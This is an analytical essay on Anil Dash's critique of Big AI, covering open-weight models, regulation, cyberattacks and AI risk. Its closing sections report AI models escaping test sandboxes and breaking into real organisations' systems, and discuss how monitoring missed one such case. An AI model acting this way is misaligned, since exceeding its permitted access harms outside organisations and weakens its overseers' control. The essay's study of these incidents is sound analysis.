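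Dash wrote that CorridorKey was trained entirely on data gathered with consent. That is true of the green-screen footage. But *The Neural Network*, the documentation for one version of the tool, says that the image is first analysed by Hiera, a network developed by Meta and already trained on ImageNet. The project's own guide for AI assistants, also titled *CorridorKey*, names Hiera too. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers gathered from the web without asking the photographers.

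The licence lets anyone use CorridorKey on a commercial film, but nobody may sell the tool or offer it as a paid online service without the studio's agreement. Dash mentioned these limits and called the question of whether the tool still counts as open source "a distinction without a difference". But the definition he had asked for a year earlier requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. The studio has used its control to make money. Beeble's *CorridorKey* advertises the tool, under a direct licence, as part of an online service that charges by the frame. Digital Production's *Beeble adds CorridorKey green screen model* (2026) reported the addition six days before Dash's post.

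Downes (2025) had predicted this kind of problem in response to Dash's original list. Downes argued that AI used to be a research exercise but went corporate as soon as there seemed to be money in it, and saw no reason why its new stewards wouldn't do the same. The Beeble deal is a mild case, because the free version remains available and the people who made the tool set the terms.

### What one tool can show about LLMs

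Dash uses CorridorKey to argue that if a small studio can build AI responsibly, the biggest companies' bad behavior must be a choice. He has a point about some of that behavior, since a company could be more open about its energy use whatever kind of model it builds.

Consent is much harder. The makers of CorridorKey, which is not an LLM, could generate perfect training examples because they knew exactly what a correct answer looked like. Nobody can do this for everything people might ask a chatbot. An LLM needs an enormous amount of text on every subject, most of it written by people its maker has never met. A company could pay for that text or train on less of it, but CorridorKey doesn't show how much this would cost or how good the resulting model would be. Dash also notes that CorridorKey will never tell a child to self-harm, but that is because it can't hold a conversation, so it can't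 replace a chatbot.

The example does support his narrower view that people should build AI to suit the task, solving a specific problem for a particular community. A small model that people can inspect and run themselves might do many of the jobs that companies now give to a general one.

But Pueringer needed a general model to make CorridorKey. He built the training software with the help of a commercial AI tool, and in his instructions he advised beginners to install Google's free coding program Antigravity and ask it for help. Dash wrote in June that he hoped for something like a comet to wipe out the major AI companies and leave room for smaller ones. If that happened today, people who can't program would find it much harder to create a tool like CorridorKey. Open-weight models could replace much of what was lost, since they are only months behind, but most of them also come from large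 companies, and by the standards of Dash's own list, publishing the weights isn't enough to make a model open.

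## Regulation and risk in Dash's account

Dash promotes small, accountable AI tools partly because he doesn't expect the law to restrain the big ones. In October 2025 he called for ordinary controls on AI, but by February 2026 he no longer expected them to come from Washington. He told Galaxy Brain that some of Big AI's fiercest opponents want regulators to step in, but that this is "not happening in the United States". For example, he thinks the government should stop AI products that hurt children, but he doesn't think it will.

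Dash is more hopeful about authorities outside the federal government. In March, he wrote in *Endgame for the Open Web* (Dash, 2026) that better policy may be impossible at the federal level for now but can certainly happen locally and in other countries. He added in June, in *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI* (Dash, 2026), that some state and local governments may help. He also expects lawsuits to have some effect. In his February summary of recent interviews, he predicted that ordinary companies would start paying for the content they use with AI, if only to avoid being sued.

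Dash has been mostly right about Washington, although it has done more than he expected. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, set that deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before it is settled what they should check. They could still find real problems, but the commitments are not legally binding, unlike the controls on cars and medicines.

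The states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. This is close to the protection for children that Dash had in mind, and it came from a state, as he thought it might. In November, Dash (2026) wrote in *The new robber barons aren't ready for the fight* that people accurately see the largest tech companies as "completely unregulated", which is too strong given this law.

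Dash has also criticized forceful action by the federal government. In June, he wrote that Trump administration officials had suspended access to Anthropic's newest product. He said the officials had investments in competing companies, including SpaceX, and that nobody could judge the real risks because "no one involved is an honest broker". He therefore objects to whose interests the government serves, as well as to how little it does.

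Later that month, Willison (2026) quoted a critic who had a different objection to government limits on who may use the newest models. The critic argued that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, so every week of delay is expensive. Unlike Dash's objection, this one would still apply if the officials were honest.

### Competing with Big AI

Since he can't count on regulators, Dash wants users and developers to weaken the largest companies through competition. He proposes four tactics, each of which makes the next one easier.

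Dash first wants people to use AI through open interfaces that no AI company controls, such as a chat window, a text editor or the software that runs a coding agent. An open interface can pass each request to whichever company's model is cheapest or best. If switching is that easy, AI companies have to stay compatible with one another, and customers can replace any of them. Customers can then move work from paid models to free ones, especially if the companies keep raising prices. Dash also wants developers to build products for people who are angry about AI, offering some of the same conveniences without the things they object to.

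Dash rates progress on open interfaces and switching between suppliers as good, because mature tools exist and businesses already demand the freedom to switch. He rates free models only "okay", since they are still too clunky for most people. He admits that most people think he is crazy to believe that AI's angriest critics might accept an AI product. In August, he urged these critics to care more about winning than about being right.

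The critic's point about costs helps explain why this strategy might work. If a company earns most of its money from a model in the first few months, a free model of similar quality can cut that period short by arriving soon enough, even if it doesn't beat the newest model.

Downes (2026) replied that the problem has little to do with AI, because most of the companies promoting AI were already platforms and people had already given in to them. That is true of Google and Microsoft, which can add an assistant to a phone or an office program regardless of what interfaces volunteers build. It is less true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no platforms before their chatbots.

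Even if all four tactics worked, competition would mainly protect customers. A novelist whose books a company used for training without permission gains nothing when users switch to a free model trained on the same books. The novelist also can't easily find out what the free model was trained on. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Competition also does little for people who live next to a data center. They need someone with authority over the company, whether or not they use its products.

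### How far behind are the free models?

Dash uses the phrase "frontier minus six" for his estimate that free and open models trail the leading companies' models by about six months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

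| Open-weight model | Maker | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The gap widens after each release until another open model is released. By 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Dash's estimate is therefore slightly too pessimistic for open models overall and about right for American ones. These figures compare only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

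A delay of three to six months matters more for some jobs than for others. Dash says the free models are still great for most uses, and Mozilla found that open and closed models can both handle software tasks shorter than eight hours. The delay may be a significant disadvantage for harder work, because OpenAI's agents improved quickly at research tasks in 2026.

The larger problem is that Dash calls these models "non-commercial", although companies made every one in the table. Mozilla does describe a non-commercial model, which a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. But the evidence that open models keep up comes from companies' models, and those companies can stop publishing weights whenever it no longer suits them.

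### Open models in the hands of attackers

The plan also depends on governments allowing anyone to download a powerful model. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Dash regrets that federal regulators do so little, but a more active government might have outlawed the free models his plan needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep open models legal too, because they favor resilience over limits on who may have a model. Dash is more concerned with who has power over AI. A licensing system run by honest officials might reduce misuse, but it would also leave fewer people in control of AI.

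In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop, attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

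This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. Free models clearly helped attackers, but so did stolen access to paid ones, which a ban on open weights wouldn't have stopped. Potential victims could have protected themselves with existing measures. But many hospitals and small agencies don't follow good practice, and cheaper attacks make it profitable to target organisations that once weren't worth the effort.

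Good practice also has a limit, because one of its main rules, to install security updates promptly, only works if the update arrives before the attack. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users could get the update. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a fix and deduce what it repairs. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping the update, which is the kind of work Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

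But the people who would do such work are already under strain, as Dash pointed out in March. Volunteers maintain much of the software that runs the internet, and AI agents now constantly send them poor code disguised as useful contributions. He says dozens of popular projects have restricted contributions from newcomers or stopped accepting them. A policy of resilience would require those maintainers to respond faster than ever.

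### Where Dash locates the danger

Dash mostly describes harms that he says are happening now, to children, workers, artists, the environment and the open web. He attributes them to the owners of AI companies and the incentives they face. He told Revolution.Social that most of OpenAI's product managers used to work at Facebook, and he thinks they would see no problem if someone asked why their product tells teenagers to harm themselves.

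Dash's argument about jobs starts with how companies sell LLM subscriptions to employers, who can lay workers off, or threaten to unless they become ten times as efficient. He says a company that wanted to help workers would advertise how much time its product gave them to think. In November he said close to a million tech workers had lost their jobs, up from half a million at the start of the year. That total doesn't show how many lost their jobs because of AI, since companies lay people off for many reasons.

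Dash's most detailed case is the open web. Websites used to let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them visitors. AI companies copy the same pages to answer questions themselves, so a site pays to serve their bots and gets hardly any visitors in return. Dash reports that traffic to publishers in areas such as tech news has fallen by more than half. Many publishers respond by putting up paywalls or blocking bots. These measures also shut out researchers and the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages.

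Dash blames billionaires for this, but in a comment with the same title as Dash's post, *Endgame for the Open Web*, Downes (2026) says Dash is vague about who the attackers are and that many of the abusive bots come from elsewhere. If so, breaking the power of Big AI would leave much of the problem in place.

Dash's focus on who owns AI also fits poorly with OpenClaw, a program that can give an AI agent control of a person's computer, passwords and accounts. On Galaxy Brain, he credited some of the breakthroughs behind it to smart programmers from the old hacker community, but he was appalled that people then used those breakthroughs to let agents run without any safeguards. He blamed the culture of Big AI, but by his own account independent programmers did much of the work, and a community-run tool can also be unsafe.

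In the same conversation, the host, Charlie Warzel, asked Dash why people inside the industry were panicking about a technology they had set out to build. Dash said some of the panic was marketing, and some was an attempt to impress powerful investors. He also allowed for real excitement about a real advance. He thinks Silicon Valley's leaders live in a sealed bubble, and that newcomers who have known only the booms in cryptocurrency and digital collectibles think this is how the industry works.

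These explanations account for enthusiasm better than fear. One of Warzel's examples was a safety researcher who had just left Anthropic and written that the world was in peril. Someone who quits has little reason to advertise the company's products. Stronger warnings followed in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. He was backing an account that two other Anthropic safety researchers also supported. Such warnings would be strange marketing because they give politicians a reason to intervene. Senator Ted Cruz soon called the risk "scary as hell". Sincere belief is therefore a more likely explanation than salesmanship, though this doesn't show that Hubinger is right about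 the danger.

In October 2025, Dash wrote that the first and most credible critiques of AI came from big tech workers whose employers pushed them out for giving accurate warnings.

Dash does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks AI could escape human control or cause extinction. When he called a threat "existential" in March, he meant a threat to the open web. His remark about honest brokers is about not knowing whom to trust, and doesn't imply that he thinks the risk is low. His use of Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase doesn't mean he agrees with them about superintelligence.

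### Break-ins during testing

In the summer of 2026, AI models did harm that was hard to attribute to their owners' intentions. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They had reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 tests of its own models' hacking ability. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to systems at three real organisations.

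In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It still judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Dash's test of suitability to task could easily miss this kind of harm. A hacking test measures whether a model gets into the target. If the model breaks into the wrong company on the way, its score doesn't reflect the damage, whether it passes or fails. The testers could have made harm to outsiders a criterion, but they thought the model couldn't reach any. Task tests work best when testers can foresee the possible damage as easily as the benefit.

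The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has concluded that events like these refute the normal technology thesis. His conclusion is understandable, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can control from outside, and a tool like a spreadsheet doesn't break into another company's network.

Their defenders can reply that this was ordinary carelessness with a powerful tool. Ross McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, said OpenAI's incident was more about containment than about an attacker. He argued that security basics three decades old still decided the outcome. The companies had also chosen to run the models without their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that AI would be safe without limits on its access. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million records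 and found no further cases.

The reply saves the thesis, but it doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that control without alignment is fairly easy. They rely partly on monitoring, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until at least August, after its first search had missed the records. This happened even though Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to avoid such accidents and employs many people who worry about them.

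Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions, so this wasn't a simple containment failure. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. But when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, so better information about its surroundings would not have been enough. Newer Claude models attacked less, so training can apparently help, but it is closer to alignment than to outside control.

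### Chasing superintelligence

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport blames the companies' ambitions. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic don't know how to build superintelligence but behave recklessly because they think they can, and that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He says OpenAI took a common kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies behind poor barriers to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one will finish the course before it crashes.

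Newport expects more "cyber mayhem" of this sort rather than a catastrophe. His claim that "many, many key technical innovations" are still missing is weaker than his argument that the companies are reckless. A reader pointed out that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning benchmark, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. That doesn't prove superintelligence is near, but it makes Newport's claim harder to accept. His argument about recklessness holds either way, since the companies' carelessness is even more dangerous if they are close to superintelligence.

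The same reader objected that models from Meta and Moonshot had also escaped their test environments, so the problem can't be limited to two companies with strange beliefs. Newport could answer that other companies have joined the same race. But any company that wants to know whether its agents can hack has to test them, whatever it believes about superintelligence, and some companies will run those tests badly.

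Newport agrees with Dash that companies cause avoidable harm in how they develop AI, but disagrees about their motive. Dash emphasizes money and power, while Newport says conversations with sources connected to the companies have increasingly convinced him that faith in superintelligence drives much of the companies' irresponsible behavior. He grants that OpenAI's hopes of going public may also have played a part.

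The difference matters for Dash's strategy. Competition or public anger could make reckless experiments unprofitable, which should lead a company that wants only profit to give them up, but a company that believes it is saving humanity may continue at a loss. Free models could even increase the risk, because a lab with only a few months to earn back its costs has more reason to rush the next model through testing.
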